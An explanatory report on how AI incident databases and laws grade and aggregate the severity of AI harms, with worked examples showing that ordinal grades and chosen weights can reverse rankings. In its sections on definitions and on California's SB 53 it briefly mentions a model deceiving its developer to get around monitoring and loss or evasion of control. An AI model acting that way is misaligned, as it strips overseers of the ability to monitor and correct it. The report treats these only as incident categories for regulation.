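# Severity weighting and aggregation in AI incident databases

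## What a single risk figure for AI incidents is made from

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or came close to causing it. AI incident databases collect these events, mostly from news reports. A plain count gives every incident the same weight, however severe it was. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records that one database added between May and July 2026. One describes scammers who reportedly used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. Another concerns a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part.

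To weight incidents by severity, an analyst grades how bad each event was and converts the grade into a number. The analyst then aggregates the numbers, combining them into one figure for a year, a company or a type of system. Each step requires a choice that the records don't determine, and reasonable people who choose differently can rank the same two years in opposite order.

### The main databases

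The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020 and whose records are written by human editors. The editors' rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), distinguishes a report, which is a source document such as a news article or court filing, from an incident ID, which is the editors' own short account of one event. One ID can have many reports. For example, the record on OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police before a school shooting in British Columbia has 45. IDs had reached at least 1836 by late November 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page, but the number of live incidents is probably a little lower because editors retire duplicates.

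The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs by far the largest collection, the largely automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software labels each event and gives a reason for the label. The OECD's displayed count rose from about 18,935 around 10 November 2026 to about 19,565 on 2 December, an increase of some 630 entries in three weeks, compared with 148 in three months for the AIID.

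Charlie Pownall founded the third, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), in 2019, according to the research blog beSpacific. It began as a private project on reputational risk and has since become an open, public-interest resource, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry.

The three databases overlap and don't all record the same kind of thing, so their sizes can't simply be added up. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the databases as they stood in early September 2026. They used language models to discard OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and then to group records of the same event. That left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The OECD figure is about a third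 of what the monitor's counter showed two months later.

Few people want to read 9,001 records to find out whether things are getting worse, and a single number per year seems to show it. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports of AI incidents in the AIID rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts the same database as one point per year. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, interviewed people in government safety institutes, industry, civil society and universities, and found a consistent need to know which harms are growing in frequency or severity. A count doesn't measure severity, so weights are used to add it.

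### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An analyst weighting the records first needs to know what kind of event each one describes. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an incident as involving actual harm and a hazard as involving only potential harm. The hazard class is broad. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's monitor listed as a hazard Elon Musk's warnings, in interviews and podcasts, that AI might lead to human extinction, under the harm type "Physical (death)". A day earlier it had listed automated cyberattacks on two Greek ministries, which defenders stopped before they did any damage. The Greek case is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, while the Musk entry is an opinion about the future. If an analyst graded every entry by its potential harm, Musk's interviews would have to go at the top of the scale because they warn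 of extinction.

The AIID's editors, however, count near misses as incidents, which they call "near harm", and file a danger that has not yet produced any event as an "issue". Atherton and McGregor classify an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury or loss. An event qualifies if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because then a safeguard worked as intended. The same foiled attack might therefore raise the AIID's count of incidents but not the OECD's.

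Legislators have added their own definitions, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is harmed. Figures based on different definitions aren't comparable, however carefully the analyst chooses the weights.

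### Five steps from records to a figure

The procedure has five steps.

1. Decide what counts as one incident.
2. Grade the incident's harms.
3. Turn the grades into weights.
4. Combine the harms within the incident.
5. Combine the incidents over a period.

One example from the AIID's summer batch is a $13,000 extortion scam in March 2026, in which a caller, reportedly using an AI-generated voice, posed as a Washington man's daughter.

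The first step is to decide what counts as one incident. The call is one incident if the analyst counts victims, but if the same gang made two hundred such calls, the whole operation could equally be the incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes an early case of this problem, when the AIID received reports of facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces had deployed at Palestinian checkpoints. Editors could never have kept up if every misidentification had come to light and been filed as a separate incident, so the paper proposed filing repeats as "variants" of the first case. Current AIID practice leaves room for judgement. A bounded campaign may be one incident, and a single event inside it may also get its own ID. If both records stand, a sum over IDs counts some of the harm twice. The unit also varies a great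 deal from record to record. Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users has a single ID. Twelve consecutive IDs in the same batch concern AI-generated or manipulated media in Kosovo, and several of these each cover one set of election videos. Sidhu and colleagues list where one incident begins and ends among the field's open problems.

The second step is to assign grades. The analyst has to pick the harm categories (here at least financial and psychological), decide whether to grade the harm that occurred or the harm that could plausibly have occurred, and choose a scale, such as 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade the AIID's records. Any such grades mostly rate allegations, because the AIID records what sources allege without determining whether it is true.

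In step three, each severity level gets a numerical weight. Levels 1, 2 and 3 might get weights of 1, 2 and 3, or of 1, 10 and 100. The grades give no basis for choosing between these sets, because a ranked scale gives only the order of the levels, not the distances between them.

Suppose the analyst puts the scam's financial harm at level 3 and its psychological harm at level 2. In step four, the analyst must combine the two into one number. Taking only the worse harm gives 3 under the first set of weights and 100 under the second. Adding the two gives 5 and 110. Adding therefore raises the incident's weight by two thirds under the first set and by a tenth under the second, so nobody can judge the rule in step four without knowing the weights from step three.

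Step five combines the incidents. The obvious rule is to add them up, but the analyst could also use an average, the share of incidents above some level, or the worst event of the year, each of which measures something different. The analyst also has to decide which incidents belong to the period. AIID editors date an incident by when it happened if they can, so a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 that entered the database in 2026 adds to the total for 2021. For this reason, Our World in Data warns that the numbers for past years keep changing.

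If incident *i* has grades *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, its figure is *cᵢ* = *C*(*w*(*g*₁), *w*(*g*₂), …), where *w* turns a grade into a weight and *C* combines the weights within an incident. The figure for the year is then *A*(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *cₙ*), where *A* combines the figures for its *n* incidents. The plain count that newspapers print fits the same form. Every weight is 1, *C* takes the largest weight in each incident, and *A* adds up the results. An analyst who uses the plain count has therefore still chosen weights, and they treat the mildest incident as equal to the most severe.

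### Severity, frequency, exposure and risk

Severity, frequency, exposure and risk are easy to confuse, and even a well-made total does not measure risk. Severity is how bad the harm from an event was. Frequency is how often events occur, per year or per unit of use. Exposure is the amount of use during which events can occur, such as miles driven or messages sent; Mengesha and colleagues define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Risk is how likely future harms of each size are, given how people will use the system. Its simplest summary is an expected value: exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × average severity.

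The number of incidents in a database equals exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × the share of incidents that somebody reports and an editor or a program files. Suppose a robotaxi service makes 10 million trips in its first year, with 2 incidents per million trips, and half of those 20 incidents reach the database. In its second year it makes 40 million trips, with 1 incident per million, and three quarters of those 40 incidents reach the database. The number of incidents recorded per year rises from 10 to 30, even though a passenger's risk per trip has halved.

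Severity weights do not correct for changes in use and in reporting. They multiply each recorded incident by a number, so those changes still affect the weighted total. Editors cause some of the changes. Atherton explains that the Kosovo cluster came from a deliberate search backwards in time through local coverage, and asks readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. According to the guide, incident counts in general should not be treated as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure.

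That figure is hard to find, and the choice of denominator can reverse the apparent trend. The OECD says on its monitor's front page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share helps correct for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it isn't a rate of harm per use, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI.

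A case study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much the first step and the missing denominator can change a figure. They tried to count the conversations in which US users sought support over suicide or self-harm and an AI system encouraged it or failed to discourage it. For 2024, a language model found two matching AIID entries, covering two conversations. For 2025, it found twelve entries, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the twelve concern individual people, so nearly all of that range must come from the other six, which are safety tests and composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The harm grew sixfold if measured by entries and at least five-thousandfold if measured by conversations. Neither number accounts for the increase in people seeking this kind of support from chatbots in 2025.

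Their remedy is to compare trends instead of estimating the absolute level. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use is rising. Rough estimates of both can show this, provided that their biases stay about the same from year to year. The researchers draw no conclusion when the plausible range for either quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude. This approach seems right for the question they ask, but it still requires weights. When harm includes both frightening conversations and deaths, somebody has to decide how many frightening conversations count as much as one death.

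### Two registers

To set the other difficulties aside, suppose that two registers each hold 1,000 incidents from the same period and cover the same amount of use. Reporting is complete, everyone agrees on where one incident ends and the next begins, and each incident involves a single harm with an undisputed severity grade.

| Severity level | Register A | Register B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 700 |
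| 2 | 90 | 300 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only the weights and the rule for combining incidents still have to be chosen. A count can't distinguish the registers. Register B has 300 incidents at level 2 or above and Register A has 100, but A has ten at level 3 or above and B has none. These figures don't settle which register is worse.

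## How AI incident databases grade severity

Unlike the incidents in the two registers, real incidents don't come with undisputed grades. Someone has to write a severity scale, and then a person or a language model has to read a few news reports and decide where the incident falls on it.

### An early scale that mixed harm with near harm

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote an early severity scale for the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2021 and graded 100 incidents on it. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. The AIID's *CSETv0* page defines five levels. Negligible harm is a minor inconvenience or expense. Minor harm is limited damage to property, civil liberties or the political system. Moderate harm means injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on somebody's financial, social or political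 interests. Severe harm means a small number of deaths or grave injuries, or disruption across a region or country. Critical harm means many deaths, or serious disruption on a national or global scale.

Every level above negligible also covers harm that nearly happened, so a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and one missing a pedestrian by a few inches can both be graded severe. The annotators recorded in a separate field whether harm had occurred, but they marked only 41 incidents as harm caused and 15 as near misses. The other 44 were unclear, so an analyst who wants to grade only harm that occurred can't simply filter out the near misses.

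The scale also gives a single grade to all the harm in an incident, so the annotator has to weigh different kinds of harm, such as a broken arm and a disrupted election, against each other before the analyst sees any number. The grades look inconsistent even for deaths, which should be the easiest harm to establish. The definitions put any death at severe or above. The annotators graded 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and called 16 unclear, which leaves at most one critical. But they recorded loss of life in eight incidents, so at least one fatal incident must have a grade below severe or no grade.

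CSET's next framework, presented in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), separated harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light because low sun blinds its sensors. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If nobody is near the junction, it is only an "issue", meaning that harm could plausibly occur later. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work because good measures were still being researched, especially for intangible harms.

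The annotators agreed most readily about deaths and more often disagreed about whether an intangible harm had occurred at all. When annotators can't agree that there was any harm, they are unlikely to agree on how severe it was. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say the fans watching at home were disappointed, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered real distress.

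### Five levels in each category

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades each kind of harm separately. Its first version, which Mylius described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), took ten harm categories from CSET's work and gave each a five-level scale, with numerical criteria where possible. An incident therefore gets ten grades instead of one, so a broken arm doesn't have to be ranked against harm to an election.

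The tracker now has thirteen harm categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse as the additions. Level 1, negligible, also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a 1 for privacy may mean a trivial leak or no leak. In some categories, almost every incident is graded 1. Only one incident has a higher grade for direct environmental damage, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page.

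The most detailed published thresholds come from a related project by MIT FutureTech, a research group that surveyed experts about how much harm 24 AI risks might do by 2030. It gave the experts definitions of five severity levels in each of ten categories. Four of these categories are enough to show how the scale works.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
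|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data | No impact to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions |
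| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule |

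The tracker may not use these cut-offs today. Its current taxonomy describes severity levels in words, from negligible to catastrophic, without figures, and the survey has no definitions for the tracker's three newer categories. But the two scales are closely related. MIT FutureTech credits its definitions to CSET and to Mylius, who built the tracker, and the survey's ten categories are the tracker's original ten. The survey's thresholds are therefore probably a good guide to how the tracker grades deaths and financial losses, though an analyst who needs the exact cut-offs would need to confirm them with the tracker's team.

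### How wide the levels are

The scale for physical harm is coarsest near the top. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 casualties and level 4 runs from there to a million deaths, a range of about four orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and Frase mention the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and in which an algorithmic system played a part. Counted as one incident, the crashes would be a level 4, and so would an event that killed 900,000 people. Yet accidents with 99 and 100 deaths would get different grades.

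The money scale is more regular, since levels 2, 3 and 4 each span a factor of 100. The $13,000 extortion scam in Washington gets a 2, as would a $900,000 fraud. But level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no grade. The property scale has the same gap. It looks like a mistake, but a grader would still have to round such a loss up or down, and rounding up would put it at the same level as the collapse of the world economy.

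Other categories have few numbers or none. In the human and civil rights column, levels 2 and 3 both concern harm to thousands of people. They are distinguished by adjectives, with level 2 covering "significant to severe" restrictions and level 3 covering "major to widespread" violations. Two careful readers could easily disagree about which level applies.

Mylius intends the levels only to rank harms within a category, and states that he doesn't claim equal levels in different categories are equally bad. The thresholds imply no consistent exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or a loss of $100 million, which is $1 million per death, and ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. An analyst who computes an index from the tracker's grades by giving every level 4 harm the same weight is therefore assuming an equivalence between categories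 that the grades weren't designed to express.

Some serious harms never reach the upper levels of a severity scale. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response, with level 4 as the usual severity threshold, and tested it on ten incidents. One was the mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. Another was psychological harm from chatbots, for which they cited OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Regulators treated both as severe, but both scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none, because the numerical descriptors didn't cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity.

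The tracker's new category for psychological harm may close part of that gap, but it doesn't settle whether graders should assess a single event or a group of related events. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single deepfake image might be a 2 or a 3, while the millions of images together come to a 4 or a 5. Their procedure escalated both cases only because it assessed related events as a group. The MIT tracker grades one incident at a time and, according to its own taxonomy, doesn't capture harm that builds up across many events. So the decision about where an incident begins and ends can by itself change the grade by two levels.

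Counting potential harm can change a grade just as much. Gomez and colleagues also examined a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. They graded the harm that occurred at level 2 or 3 and the harm attackers could have done at level 4 or 5.

### How a language model assigns the grades

Grading incidents by hand is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that annotators had applied CSET's second taxonomy to 214 of more than 750 incidents. Mylius used a language model so that grading could keep up with the database.

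In the version Mylius described in April 2025, the tool calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. On the first call, the model reads the news reports, summarises the incident and lists the harms by category. On the second, it gets only that structured list and grades each harm. Mylius kept the journalists' commentary out of the second call because it had contributed to wrong grades, but this means the model can't grade a harm it missed on the first call. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision and a rating of whether the reports contained enough information, so a reader who doubts a grade can at least see how the tool justified it.

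Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity grade one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off, in some cases because the reports were thin or contradicted one another. Differences were more common in categories without numbers. On the survey's thresholds, an error of one point could mean a hundredfold difference in money, or the difference between one death and several hundred thousand.

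A spot-check compares the model's grades with one person's opinion, but people also disagree with each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured how much people disagreed with each other and with the models. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents. Each gave every incident ten severity grades, one for each of the original categories, which produced 100 pairs of grades. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus grade for each harm. Eight language models graded the same incidents using the same instructions, and the researchers compared the models' grades with the consensus.

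The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa. It works on the squared distance between two grades, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. Let *D* be the average squared distance between the two reviewers' grades for the same harm. Let *D*₀ be the average that would result from shuffling each reviewer's grades and pairing them at random. Then

κ = 1 − *D* / *D*₀.

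The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers' severity ratings scored 0.31, so their squared disagreement was 69% of what random pairing would have produced. Under a common convention, 0.31 is "fair", the second-lowest of five grades for agreement above chance.

The two reviewers could still have agreed on most grades. An incident rarely causes ten kinds of harm, so most of the 100 grades were probably 1s, and two people who mostly write 1 will often agree by chance. Suppose both reviewers give 90 harms a 1 and 2 harms a 3, and they disagree on the other 8, with each reviewer giving a 3 to four that the other gives a 1. They agree on 92 of the 100 grades, yet kappa is only about 0.29. A low kappa does show that the reviewers had trouble agreeing on which harms were not negligible, and a severity-weighted total depends almost entirely on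 those harms.

Several models matched or beat the 0.31 without any change to their instructions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 beat it by the most. This evidence supports the tracker's claim that its model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the experts didn't agree very well.

The comparison also slightly favors the models. The researchers compared each model with a consensus reached after discussion, but compared each reviewer with the other reviewer. That consensus is likely to contain fewer mistakes than one person's first reading, so a model could beat 0.31 without grading better than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare both the models and the reviewers with the consensus of a separate panel.

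Repeating the grading is of limited help because a model can make the same mistake every time. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest candidate to take over the tracker's grading, gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, averaged over severity and four other classifications. Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight models, although it was among the best on severity. A consistent model does make the yearly figures less noisy.

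The pilot's ten incidents are a very small sample for a tracker that covers 1,600 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). The researchers chose them to cover different types of risk, not different levels of severity, so the sample may include hardly any 4s or 5s and is weak evidence of how well anyone grades the worst events. The researchers also warn that language models tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow part of a scale, which would matter most for those events. The pilot didn't test the three new categories, including psychological harm, where agreement is likely to be hardest. The team plans a larger study.

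### The OECD's levels

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* grades hazards and incidents on separate scales. It has two grades for hazards (hazard and serious hazard) and three for incidents (incident, serious incident and disaster). A near miss therefore can't receive the same grade as a death, which was possible on CSET's early scale.

In the OECD's monitor, a language model fills in the severity of each entry, along with its title, harm type and country. According to the OECD, the model works from three articles in different outlets when the entry is created, usually within days of the event. The grade therefore reflects early coverage. The monitor adds articles to an existing entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. If an injured person dies a month later, the first entry might keep a grade that is too low while the death appears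 as a second incident.

### Laws as scales with one cut

A law that requires companies to report serious incidents also grades severity, but with a single threshold. Companies only have to report incidents above it.

Sidhu and colleagues quote the EU AI Act as defining a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: a single death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline is 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest. These deadlines roughly rank incidents by urgency, so the shorter one for infrastructure doesn't imply that a power cut is worse than a death.

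Three of the four outcomes require someone to decide what "serious" means, and the other requires a legal finding. Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable threshold for serious harm to health. They also object that, before applying the test for the third outcome, developers would have to work out which obligations protect fundamental rights and how to recognize a breach in their own data.

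The duty to report has also been delayed in practice. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) said the duty would start in August 2026 for providers of high-risk systems, under Article 73 of the Act. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which moved the core rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The postponed rules are in a different chapter from Article 73, but they include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably apply to few systems before then. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents, under Article 55.

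California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), and covers only the most advanced models. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets a different bar for each kind of "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, counts if it results in death or bodily injury.
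- Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts. The law defines such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
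- A model's deception of its developer counts without any injury, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The severity needed for an incident to qualify thus depends on the cause. Gomez and colleagues treat 50 people and $1 billion as thresholds for the harm itself. On that reading, a chemical attack that killed 50 people with a model's help would fall just short, while one injury after a loss of control would qualify. The wording could also mean that the danger has to be that large but the resulting harm can be smaller.

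New York's RAISE Act adopts almost the same definition as California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The two states differ more on reporting deadlines, with California allowing 15 days and New York allowing 72 hours under *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Both require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

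None of these thresholds lines up with the levels in MIT's survey. A single death, which makes an incident serious in the EU, is level 3. Fifty-one deaths, enough to meet the American test, are also level 3, but $1.1 billion in property damage, which meets the same test, is level 4. Fifty-one serious injuries without a death could be only level 2. An analyst therefore can't count legally reportable incidents by counting those graded 4 and above, or 3 and above.

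Financial regulation has a less abrupt model. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on digital failures at financial firms, which use several measurable criteria at once, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or more than €100,000 in losses. The rules also require firms to group related incidents with the same root cause. A data breach that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm would fall far below California's thresholds, but rules of this kind could be written to cover it.

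From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and its New York counterpart must do the same from 2028. The summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, so unless the states publish more than a count, an incident that injures one person will count the same as one that kills 5,000.

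## What arithmetic a ranked scale allows

A ranked, or ordinal, scale fixes only the order of its levels, so its digits are labels. An analyst could replace them with the letters A to D without losing any information from the graders. If a conclusion changes when the levels get different labels in the same order, it came from the choice of labels rather than the incidents.

### Four kinds of scale

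*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes four kinds of scale by their permissible transformations, meaning the ways of changing all the numbers that leave the information intact. Stevens was replying to a committee that the British Association for the Advancement of Science had appointed in 1932 to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its members still disagreed in their final report in 1940. They had used a loudness scale he helped invent as their test case, and he argued that the real dispute was about the word "measurement".

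| Scale | Permissible relabelling | Example | Summaries it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any that keeps different things distinct | Football players' numbers | Counts, most common class |
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | *x* becomes *ax*, with *a* positive | Length, weight | Coefficient of variation |

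Each row permits fewer relabellings than the row above it, so its numbers carry more information. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, which means that differences between their values can be compared.

Stevens held that a summary suits a scale only if permissible relabelling leaves it intact. Measurement theorists later applied the same test to statements, calling a statement meaningful if no permissible relabelling can change whether it is true. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) presents this definition in order to argue against it. Under the definition, "today is warmer than yesterday" is meaningful, but "today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not, because 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F.

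### Summaries that survive relabelling

Two registers show how much arithmetic an ordinal scale still allows. Register A has 900, 90, 9 and 1 incidents at severity levels 1 to 4, and register B has 700, 300, 0 and 0.

The median is valid on a ranked scale because the incident in the middle of the ranking stays there if the analyst relabels the levels without changing their order. But if a register has an even number of incidents and the middle two are at levels 2 and 3, the usual median of 2.5 assumes that a point halfway between the levels exists, and Stevens rules out that kind of interpolation. The median is valid for A and B but does not distinguish them, since it is level 1 in both.

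Other percentiles are also valid on a ranked scale, but they can order A and B differently. The 80th percentile is level 1 in A and level 2 in B, so B looks worse, but the 99.5th percentile is level 3 in A and level 2 in B, so A looks worse.

The share of incidents at or above a given level also doesn't depend on how the levels are labeled, but it gives the same mixed result, with B looking worse at level 2 or above and A looking worse at level 3 or above. MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports a similar finding, that the toxic and malicious content category has had fewer "negligible" classifications each year over the past seven years. If the share of negligible grades has fallen, that holds under any labels. The page also describes this as an increase in severity, which is a stronger claim, because the share above "negligible" could rise while the share at the top two levels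 falls.

A ranked scale gives the order of its grades but not the distances between them, so it doesn't support means, sums, products or any other calculation that uses those distances. One such calculation is the weighted kappa of 0.31 between the MIT pilot study's two reviewers, which would have been different on a scale labelled 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

### How the ranking of A and B reverses

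The weights below all respect the order of the levels, so each set is a permissible relabelling of the others.

| Weights for levels 1 to 4 | Total for A | Total for B | Worse register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1,111 | 1,300 | B |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 3,700 | 3,700 | Neither |
| 1, 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 | 1,099,900 | 30,700 | A |

If the labels 1 to 4 serve as the weights, the average grade is 1.111 in A and 1.300 in B, so an analyst who publishes those averages would conclude that B's incidents are more severe. If the weights instead rise a hundredfold per level, A's total is about 36 times B's, and A's single level 4 incident makes up more than nine tenths of A's total.

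It helps to build the total up one step at a time. Let *N*ₖ be the number of incidents at level *k* or above, and *w*ₖ the weight of level *k*. Every incident contributes *w*₁. Those that reach level 2 contribute the extra step *w*₂ − *w*₁, those that reach level 3 contribute a further *w*₃ − *w*₂, and so on:

total = *w*₁*N*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₁)*N*₂ + (*w*₃ − *w*₂)*N*₃ + (*w*₄ − *w*₃)*N*₄.

A has 200 fewer incidents than B at level 2 or above, 10 more at level 3 or above and 1 more at level 4. Therefore

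total for A − total for B = −200(*w*₂ − *w*₁) + 10(*w*₃ − *w*₂) + (*w*₄ − *w*₃).

Whether A or B is worse depends only on the size of the steps between weights. If each weight is *r* times the one below it, A's score minus B's has the same sign as *r*² + 10*r* − 200, which factors as (*r* − 10)(*r* + 20). A is therefore worse when *r* is above 10, and B is worse when *r* is between 1 and 10.

The same formula shows when no relabelling can reverse a ranking. Relabelling can change the size of the steps between levels, but every step stays positive. If one register has at least as many incidents as the other at or above every level, and more at or above some level, every nonzero term in the difference has the same sign, so that register is worse under any weights that rise with severity. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. A third register with 650, 330, 15 and 5 incidents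 at the four levels would dominate both A and B. If each register has more incidents than the other at or above some level, an analyst can make either one rank as worse by making the right step large enough.

When the registers differ in size, the analyst has to choose between two versions of the test. Dominance in counts shows which register has the larger total, provided that all the weights are positive, and dominance in shares shows which has the higher average. A growing database will often pass in counts simply because the later year has more incidents at every level. Passing in shares is harder, and that version is the one to use for judging whether the typical recorded incident is getting worse. Both versions take only a few comparisons, and an analyst should run the test before choosing any weights, because if it passes, the direction of the change doesn't depend on them.

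### Risk matrices, failure analysis and software flaws

Safety engineers and security analysts have been doing arithmetic on ranked grades for decades, and their critics have found the same fault.

A risk matrix is a grid of frequency grades against severity grades, in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. The mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can also put a smaller risk in a higher cell. Suppose a matrix divides frequency at 10 events a year and severity at $1 million per event. A hazard with 12 events a year at $50,000 each costs $600,000 a year and falls in the "frequent but minor" cell, which might be medium. A hazard with 8 events a year at $800,000 each costs $6.4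 million a year but falls in the lowest cell.

Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance, when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. That should worry anyone who wants to put AI incidents in a matrix, since mild incidents are probably much more common than severe ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a later paper that *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021)

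 is the full citation for, makes the case for replacing the grades with ranges of values, ratio scales and probability distributions.

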